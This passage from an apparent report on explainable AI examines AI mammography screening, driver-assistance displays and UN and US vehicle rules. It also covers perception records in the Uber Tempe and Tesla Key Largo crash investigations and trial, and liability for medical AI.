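The case for adopting the software rests on detection and recall rates, the outcomes the study was designed to compare. Radiologists chose the AI viewer for about 40% of individual readings, although it gave no reasons for its judgements. The study didn't establish why they chose it, but the lack of explanations evidently didn't stop them from using it. Eisemann and colleagues report that MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, also found more cancers with AI. They criticise MASAI and similar studies for small samples and a narrow range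 of sites, equipment and radiologists.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the examinations tagged "normal", which made up 57% of the total. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. Under that arrangement, no radiologist would read most mammograms, so there would be no one to use an explanation of the software's output.

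## Explanations in driver assistance

A driver often has much less time than a radiologist to check what a system has detected. Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h with its driver assistance on, and a stationary van blocks the lane 120 metres ahead. Hard braking takes about 58 metres, so if the car does not react, the driver has about two seconds to start braking. Looking at a screen to find out whether the system has detected the van could use up that time.

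Drivers are not trained to read the output of a perception system, but the concepts are easier than those in medicine, since anyone can see whether there is a van on the road. However, the driver has to check the screen while watching the road, which is difficult.

How closely the driver has to watch depends on the level of automation. With driver assistance (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. Cars at higher levels can operate without a driver, at least under set conditions. Many experiments on explanations in cars concern Level 3 and above, where an explanation may only have to reassure someone who isn't driving.

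### What a driver can learn from the screen

The screen in a Tesla shows the vehicles, people and lane markings that the system has detected, along with the path the car plans to take. Many other cars show a simpler picture, such as the lane lines and the vehicle in front. Like other labelled boxes, these pictures show the system's outputs but do not explain them.

If a driver can see a van through the windscreen but not on the car's display, the system may have missed it, or it may have detected the van but not drawn it, because the display leaves out some objects or lags behind the road. The driver cannot tell which has happened and should get ready to brake either way. Seeing the van on the display is also less reassuring than it seems, because the software that plans the car's path may still not react to it.

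The display is unlikely to help much in an emergency, because a driver who has already seen a hazard can brake without checking the screen, and one who hasn't seen it won't notice that it is missing from the screen. The display could help over weeks of ordinary driving if the driver noticed, for example, that motorcycles tend to disappear from it in low sun. But the same driver would also see thousands of correctly drawn cars and might conclude that the system misses nothing.

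### Spoken reasons in a simulator

One of the best-known experiments used speech, which lets drivers keep their eyes on the road. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second earlier, a voice gave one of three messages, and a fourth group heard nothing:

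- **How:** "Car is braking."
- **Why:** "Obstacle ahead."
- **Both:** "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."

"Obstacle ahead" resembles a concept explanation because it names something the car has detected that the driver can look for. Students who heard a reason, with or without the "how" message, rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. On an index combining these four ten-point ratings, the average was 24.3 with a reason and 21.4 without.

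The effect on safety was less clear. Koo and colleagues recorded six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect on only one, the number of times the car ran over the edge of the road. Students who heard only the "how" message did this 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. Among students who did not hear the "how" message, hearing the reason made no difference. If the messages had no effect, six independent measures would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

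Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. Students given the full message kept to their lane best, but it also made them more anxious. The size of the effect on anxiety is uncertain because the published averages run in the opposite direction to the scale the paper describes. As with the clinicians who liked written explanations best, the format people preferred was not the one associated with the best performance.

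The automatic brakes reacted to real hazards and the messages were true, so the experiment could not show whether giving a reason helps drivers notice when the system has missed something. If the car missed the van, the driver would hear no message, just as on an empty road.

### Trust, awareness and taking over

Other experiments have mostly measured trust, mental effort and "situation awareness", which means knowing what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Trust is the easiest of these to raise. University of Michigan researchers found that an autonomous car's explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. That finding is useful to a company that wants people to ride in its cars, but it doesn't establish that passengers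 trust reliable cars more than unreliable ones.

In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), some drivers received limited information about the situation on the road and others received more. Both versions raised trust compared with no information, but only the fuller one raised awareness, mainly because drivers understood the obstacles better. The limited version thus increased drivers' trust without giving them the understanding to justify it. The evidence that the fuller version raised awareness is modest because drivers rated their own awareness. They also had a second task to do, so the study fits a more automated car better than one that drivers must supervise constantly.

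More detailed explanations are not always better. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared explanations at three levels. For a stopped van, these might be "van ahead", "the van has stopped and is blocking the lane" and "the car will stop behind the van". Trust was highest at the middle level, which helps people understand the situation. But it also took more mental effort than no explanation, especially when the explanation was only visual. Someone riding in a highly automated car can spare that effort more easily than a driver with two seconds to brake.

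In 2021, Colley and colleagues tested a display that shows nearly everything the perception system recognises. It colours the view of the road by category, such as road, vehicle or person. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that such an overlay improved situation awareness without changing trust or mental effort. This is a better result than a rise in trust alone, but it concerned highly automated vehicles, and someone who knows more about the scene may still not notice that the system has missed part of it.

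The same review suggests that the effect of an explanation depends on what it shows. In one experiment, showing the car's own planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. In another, the benefit of a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view, depended on how complex the scene was and how the person drove. Studies in real vehicles found that showing detected situations and the planned path made the system more useful and pleasant to use, and helped keep trust at an appropriate level.

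The 2026 study followed 74 people over three days. Repeated sessions are better than a single drive because people may pay attention to a new display at first and ignore it later. Three days is still short compared with the years someone may own a car.

A direct test of safety would measure what drivers do when the system fails. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used a simulator to examine how drivers' awareness and spare mental capacity affect their reaction times and the quality of their takeovers, judged both by the drivers and from driving data. Researchers could use the same measures to test a display at Level 2. They could make the system miss a van on some drives, with and without the display, and count how many drivers brake in time. They would also need drives on which the system works, to find out whether the display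 makes drivers brake unnecessarily.

### UN Regulation 171

In much of the world, though not in the United States, an authority must approve a type of car before the maker can sell it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that also apply in many countries outside Europe. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the conditions for driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. EU law incorporates such rules either as requirements or as alternatives to its own (European Commission, 2025).

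UNECE treats over-reliance as a central risk: "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it to work every time and to supervise it less. The car must therefore give the driver enough information to supervise it. Specifically, it has to indicate:

- whether the system is active or on stand-by
- any manoeuvre that is under way, or that the system proposes
- any action the driver needs to take
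- any limit of the system that the car detects it has reached or is approaching
- any failure that the car detects

The list does not include detected objects. The closest requirement to a display of perception is that the car must continuously show the speed limit the system has determined. UNECE also wants messages to help drivers understand what the system is about to do. A manufacturer could use a picture of the surrounding traffic for this, but does not have to.

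In Koo's terms, the regulation requires "how" and leaves "why" optional. For example, the system may propose a lane change only if there is a justifiable reason, but the rules on driver information require it to announce the lane change, not the reason. The students in Koo's study were worst at staying on the road when they heard "how" alone. That is a reason to test such messages, although Koo's spoken warnings about emergency braking differ a good deal from a visual proposal to change lanes.

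The regulation even discourages drivers from studying a dashboard display. The car must monitor where the driver looks, and UNECE does not count the dashboard or instrument panel as relevant to the driving task. Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away from the relevant areas for five seconds must get a request to look back. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must issue a stronger warning within three more seconds, then a demand to take control within another five, and eventually bring itself to a stop. Someone who spent five seconds comparing the boxes on a dashboard screen with the traffic would therefore count as inattentive. An overlay on the windscreen might avoid this, because the driver would still be facing the road.

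Driver monitoring also has limits. At 110 km/h the car covers about 150 metres in the first five seconds, more than the distance to the van. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring detects physical signs of inattention but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving.

The approval authority gets much fuller explanations than the driver does. The maker has to describe what the system can detect, list its inputs and how each one affects the car's behaviour, and justify any limit that the system cannot detect. The authority must judge whether the maker's explanation of its safety concept is "understandable, logical", and it also checks difficult scenarios, such as those with an object that is hard to detect. But these explanations describe the design, which may not reveal what a network has learned, as with the melanoma photographs that contained rulers.

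The rules are also moving towards less physical involvement by the driver. An April 2026 proposal would allow cars to omit the prompt to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. In June, UNECE's member countries adopted further amendments to Regulation 171 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026)). Norway had welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system might bring assistance too close to automation.

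### Tesla's system in poor visibility

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects afterwards. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 assistance. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew this reporting for three years in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information. The order does not regulate what a car must show its driver.

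Such reports led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2024 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD (Supervised) is a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. Its software should detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver.

NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that more crashes went unreported, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify.

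In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation, which now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA (2026)). It has so far focused on warnings and has not found that the display misled anyone. That focus makes sense in fog, when the driver may not see the vehicle ahead. If the display omits that vehicle too, the road looks clear on the screen, while a timely alert at least prompts the driver to slow down.

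In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, NHTSA asked Tesla to recreate what each driver would have seen on the car's screen just before and during the crash. It also asked for drawings of the car's planned path with the relevant road users. If a recreation shows an empty lane where there was a vehicle, a driver who could see the vehicle had a clue that the system had missed it, but the picture might have reassured a driver who could not see it.

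Several other requests concern whether drivers had a fair chance to react:

- **Timing:** how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and hand over control.
- **The alert itself:** why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what tests Tesla did on drivers' ability to respond.
- **Engagement:** how the design keeps drivers involved when no alert about their attention is active.
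- **Understanding:** how well customers' expectations match what the system can do in poor visibility.

NHTSA also asked how often the visibility software is right and wrong, and whether changes to reduce false braking had made it miss more real problems. These figures correspond to error detection in the medical experiments, except that here another program has to catch the perception system's mistakes. Warnings that sound too often are also a problem, because drivers may learn to ignore them.

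Drivers' trust depends on public statements about the system as well as on the screen. The letter lists 15 such statements and asks Tesla whether each implies more capability than the system has. One is Elon Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions". If a driver believed this before buying the car, an accurate picture of the surrounding traffic may do little to correct it. Regulation 171 forbids makers from misleading customers about a system's capabilities.

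### Safety cases for automated driving

When nobody has to supervise the car, an explanation can't help a driver catch its mistakes as they happen, so regulators need other grounds for trust. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. There are two versions, because some countries approve vehicles in advance and others do not. The version for countries with advance approval is draft UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on July 30, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

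Both versions centre on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The maker must show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and must set out its claims, its arguments and the evidence for them (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). To support a claim that the car detects pedestrians at night, for example, the maker would argue that its tests cover the relevant roads, clothing and weather, and would submit the results. A faithful explanation of what the network responds to could strengthen the argument, for instance by showing that the network does not depend on street lamps, but the explanation could not replace the test results.

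The rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring after sale than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). They also cover the system's interactions with its user. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety council proposed that the car should bring itself to a safe state if a user who is due to take over is not suitably engaged in time. Like the eye monitoring in Regulation 171, the proposal addresses whether the person is ready, but not how well they understand what the car has perceived.

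European Union law takes a similar approach. Its rules for fully automated vehicles require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, as well as a safety management system (European Union). The EU AI Act's articles on interpretable output and human oversight do not apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. It has proposed treating medical devices the same way.

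ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from the international standards body ISO, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It too calls for developers to argue, with evidence, that the AI is safe enough for its task. The engineers and assessors who read it could use a heat map or a concept test to look for faults, as an auditor of a medical system might.

| Rule | Information for the driver or user | Information for others |
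|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Status, manoeuvres, limits, failures and warnings | Design documents, tests and crash reports for the authority |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Covers safe interaction with the system | Safety case and monitoring data for the authority |
| US crash-reporting order | None | Crash reports for NHTSA |
| EU AI Act | No direct duty for type-approved vehicles | Its requirements inform future vehicle rules |
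| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not its purpose | Safety argument for engineers and assessors |

Of the new UN rules, the provisions for data recorders come closest to requiring a list of what the car detected. In February 2026, a UN working group approved definitions for recording "detected objects" (GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026)). In April, a proposed correction to the draft would also require recorders to store camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). If recorders stored both, an investigator could take the time to compare the objects the system detected with those in the images. Investigators and lawyers have already relied on perception records from less automated cars and test vehicles, including after the fatal crashes in Tempe and Key Largo.

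## Perception records in crash investigations and at trial

A perception record is stored data on what a vehicle's system detected, how it classified each object, and when. One such record covers the last seconds before an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system still under development. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel to supervise and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash, and its *Highway Accident Report* reconstructs what happened from the car's data.

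### A label that kept changing

The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
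| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane, but the system kept restarting its prediction from a single position.

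The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A consistent "pedestrian" label might still have helped, because the system could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement.

The car had enough room to stop. Its recorded speeds indicate that it was about 108 metres from the point of impact when it first detected the woman, and stopping from 45 mph within Uber's limits on automatic braking would have taken about 42 metres. By the time the system recognised the emergency, it had little more than 20 metres left. It then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. After the pause, a collision was unavoidable within the braking limits, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system only planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an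 alert. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the six seconds before the crash. NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of the system misclassifying a pedestrian or of its drivers becoming complacent. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system without fully replacing it. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

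The perception record shows that the car detected the woman much earlier than she becomes visible in the video from its cameras, but then misjudged where she was going. In the video, she appears only about two seconds before the impact, so someone who had only the video might have concluded that the car could not have detected her in time. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

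The safety driver could not see any of these labels. While the car was moving, the tablet beside her displayed its route and movement. A list of detected objects would have helped her little, since she was looking at her phone.

### The missing data in Key Largo

Uber gave the investigators its data, but after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, the following year, the victims' lawyers had to find the crash data themselves.

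On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee had to supervise it constantly. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described the crash in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph, when Autopilot's cruise control would have held it at 45 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo survived with serious injuries.

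McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, they argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers properly.

After a serious crash, a Tesla's computer normally saves its data in a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Engineers can use the snapshot to make an "augmented" video, which overlays the detected objects and the car's planned path on the camera images. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it had never received a complete snapshot from McGee's car. The plaintiffs eventually obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since 2019.

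Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents. He also confirmed that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot moments after the crash. He made the annotated video that the plaintiffs later played to the jury. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The car also plans a path straight through the parked truck.

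In the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused the plaintiffs' request to punish Tesla by ruling in their favour without a trial. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy them, but she said it had been negligent in failing to find them and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs.

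### Two readings of the same video

At trial, Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said the video showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the same video showed that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been paying attention.

The two readings are easier to compare in seconds. At a constant 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet every second.

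| Event | Distance | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the intersection, as McGee admitted | At least 1,000 feet | At least 11 seconds |
| Radar detects the SUV, according to the plaintiffs | More than 350 feet | More than 3.8 seconds |
| Video shows a vehicle detected | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot shuts itself off | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| Video shows a pedestrian detected | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

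Tesla's interpretation is right about an attentive driver, but mainly because the view was clear. McGee had 11 seconds to see the end of the road, and establishing that did not require a perception record. The detections in the video came much later.

The plaintiffs' reading depends on whether they think the car should have warned McGee or braked by itself. If it had sounded an alarm at 170 feet and McGee had taken 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, he would still have hit the SUV at roughly 55 mph. Hard automatic braking from the same point might just have stopped the car in time, since stopping from 62 mph takes about 156 feet. An alarm at 350 feet could have given McGee enough room, but that distance comes from the plaintiffs' motion for sanctions and isn't a finding by the judge. The distances in the video alone therefore support automatic braking much more strongly than a warning.

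The undisputed facts in the summary judgment order include more than the video shows. The car detected a stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, yet it gave no audible alert and never used its emergency brakes. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) counts one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. According to the court, the only alert in the final minute was a visual one when Autopilot shut itself off.

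In the same motion, Tesla agreed that the car had "properly identified" the SUV as a hazard outside its lane. But it said the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and wasn't connected to the brakes or steering. The working emergency brakes responded only to vehicles ahead in the car's own lane. Tesla argued that braking for objects elsewhere would have made cars stop for threats that didn't exist, and that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided this crash. The two sides also disputed whether McGee had disabled the emergency brakes by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, never said conclusively that the brakes should have activated.

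If Tesla's account is correct, the detected objects were like the labelled boxes that a network produces alongside a braking command. The label "pedestrian" was accurate, but deleting it would not have changed how the car drove.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Before the trial, Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

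Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal reports that she found that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside. Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The appeal was still open in July 2026, when business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla.

Washington Legal Foundation (2026) asks the Eleventh Circuit only to remove or reduce the punitive damages against Tesla. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, partly because the system met industry standards. If the Eleventh Circuit accepted only this argument, Tesla would owe far less, but the finding that it was partly to blame would stand.

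### How much the record mattered

The jurors could blame Tesla on several grounds, and most of them did not depend on what the car had detected.

| Ground | Evidence | Does it need the list of detected objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads | The owner's manual limits Autosteer, the steering function, to highways and limited-access roads, but it worked on this two-lane road | No |
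| The car did too little to keep drivers attentive | It had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, and he could restart it by shifting into park and back | No |
| The car did not warn or brake | It detected the SUV and a pedestrian | Yes |
| Tesla did not warn buyers properly | Warnings in an electronic manual, and public claims about Autopilot | No |

Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, which discusses the summary judgment opinion, highlights the first two grounds as the ones on which a reasonable jury could find the design defective. Stempel (2025) reports that the claim about warnings survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the information about Autopilot's risks in the touchscreen manual. The plaintiffs could therefore have gone to trial without the video, and in 2024 they were preparing to do so.

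Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* draws on the trial transcripts to report what the recovered data showed besides detected objects. Autopilot was on, and the car's map marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer. The map entry strengthens the argument about unsuitable roads, because the car had the information needed to block Autosteer there. Electrek is fiercely critical of Tesla and treats the missing data as a deliberate cover-up, but the judge did not find that it was one.

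It is unclear how much the jurors relied on the video, because they gave a single percentage for Tesla's fault and did not divide it among the grounds. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defence side, says the outcome of the trial depended on where drivers could use Autopilot, how well the car monitored them, and Tesla's public statements. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, and Mike Nelson, a lawyer, emphasised the same three issues in a webinar days after the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Neither had been involved in the case, and Koopman had not yet seen the transcripts. They added that the usual defence, that the driver knew the risks, was weaker because the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to Tesla's terms.

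A caption in a Tesla commercial said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", but there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. He also did not think that Elon Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car. He had still expected Autopilot to avoid a parked car, though he accepted that it was his job to watch the road. Judge Bloom cited this expectation when she ruled that his careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible.

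The dispute over the missing data may have hurt Tesla more than anything in the data. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about the missing data and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had presented it as proof of a guilty conscience. The motion also quoted Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, as telling the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. An anonymous person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". These are guesses by people with a stake in the case rather than accounts from jurors. Still, they suggest that failing to produce a perception record can hurt a company even if it believes, as Tesla said it did, that the record supports its defence.

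*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says that the design case rested on three missing features: a limit on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The list of detected objects is directly relevant only to the braking claim. Tesla has argued that a new trial is necessary if the evidence was too weak on any one theory, because nobody can tell which one persuaded the jury. If the appeals court agrees, it could overturn the verdict because of a weakness in the braking argument, even though the jurors may have reached it on other grounds.

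### Other Autopilot cases

Tesla had won two earlier trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking. Marquette Law School attributes that verdict to the driver's conduct and does not mention a perception record. In another case, a driver playing a game on his phone died when his car hit a concrete barrier, and Tesla settled just before trial. Neither case shows how a jury would treat a record of what the car had detected.

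Such records are not unusual in litigation, however. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* pointed out that Tesla was producing augmented videos in two California cases, and the company says it has supplied similar data in other lawsuits. Koopman says plaintiffs commonly obtain the operating data a Tesla sends to the company after a crash, such as whether Autopilot was on and whether the driver braked. This data often settles what the driver did, but it isn't a list of the objects the car detected.

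Access to these records still depends largely on the manufacturer. The hacker who recovered McGee's data says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today. The planned UN rules on data recorders would make such records less dependent on a company's choices, but they apply to automated driving systems, not driver assistance like Autopilot.

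### What the car detected, and why it did not react

Neither record shows why the perception system assigned its labels. Uber's data show that the system classified the woman as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another, but not what in the laser measurements caused the change. Tesla's record similarly shows when Autopilot shut itself off, but not the cause.

A heat map or a concept test might have helped Uber's engineers answer the first of these questions. The NTSB could explain most of the crash without that answer, because the worst mistake came after the classification. The software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time her label changed, and investigators could find that rule in the design description. Uber's remedy was to preserve those positions, which would have made an unstable label less harmful.

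In Key Largo the labels were correct, so explaining them would have added little. The important question was why a car that had detected an SUV and a pedestrian didn't brake. A list of detected objects doesn't show why, and the shadow-mode explanation came from the company the plaintiffs were suing. An independent expert with access to the software could test that explanation as in a concept intervention, by replaying the data with the SUV moved into the car's lane or deleted and checking whether the brake command changes.

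A car that detects a pedestrian and doesn't brake looks worse in court than one that never detects her, although both put her in equal danger. Tesla says it collected these detections to develop safer features. If such records mainly serve as evidence against the manufacturer, it has a reason to store fewer of them, and investigators of the next crash would then have only the camera images and the driver's memory.

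## Medical liability

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* watched a video of what the car had detected. Hospitals can store similar evidence, such as the heat map or mark a radiologist saw beside a scan, and either side in a malpractice case might want to show it to a jury. Whether this evidence would change who pays depends on what the patient has to prove.

### The standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor in the United States must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that his conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused her injury. A wrong diagnosis alone doesn't prove that the doctor fell below the standard, because competent radiologists also make mistakes. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that the standard has traditionally depended on custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other physicians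 normally have. Some US jurisdictions now ask instead what a "reasonable physician" would have done.

American jurors usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

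*Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* points out that radiologists are responsible for their own interpretation whether or not they rely on AI. In a claim against a radiologist, an explanation therefore matters mainly as evidence of whether she acted reasonably. If most radiologists ignore heat maps, a patient would struggle to show that ignoring one departed from usual practice, but a radiologist who didn't check them would be easier to blame if checking became routine.

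### A mark that stays on the image

Some hospitals keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. Such a record could help a radiologist who followed wrong advice. Suppose the heart-failure system gives a wrong diagnosis but lists a pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, both plainly visible on the film. The radiologist's expert witness could testify that a competent colleague would have checked those findings and reached the same conclusion.

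The record could also hurt the radiologist. If a system marks a spot in the lung that she takes for a blood vessel, and it turns out to be cancer, the stored mark would show the jury where the cancer was and that the software had pointed to it. Jurors may then judge her with a form of hindsight bias. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

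In the German screening study PRAIM, only about one in eleven safety-net alerts led to a confirmed cancer, so a radiologist who rejects such an alert is probably right most of the time. But a patient sues only when the rejection was wrong, and jurors would see that mistake without seeing the many alerts the radiologist may have rejected correctly.

### What courts have decided

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of the 51 came from outside medicine, so the figure is not a count of lawsuits over medical AI. The medical cases concerned software that hospitals use to manage care, software that doctors consult when making decisions, and software inside devices such as infusion pumps.

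*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) is the closest case to that of a radiologist using an AI system. A heart-screening program wrongly reported a "normal" result for a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects. The physicians followed the program's output, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer independently. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licensing agreement gave physicians the final decision.

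Mello and Guha do not mention any explanation of the program's output in that case. But the ruling suggests why a developer might want to show one. If the contract makes the doctor responsible for the decision, showing her the program's reasons so she can check them makes it easier for the developer to argue that she could have caught the mistake.

Patients who sue developers face further obstacles. Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it isn't a tangible object, and federal law blocks some state-court claims about devices that FDA has already cleared. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. Mello and Guha found that claims tend to fail when patients cannot identify a specific design defect. Besides showing that the software made an error, the patient has to show how and why it happened.

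A faithful explanation could be most useful to a patient here. If it showed that the heart-failure system relied on signs of a portable X-ray machine, her expert could identify the flaw and propose a safer design, such as a model trained on a better mix of X-rays. This gives a developer worried about lawsuits a reason not to store explanations.

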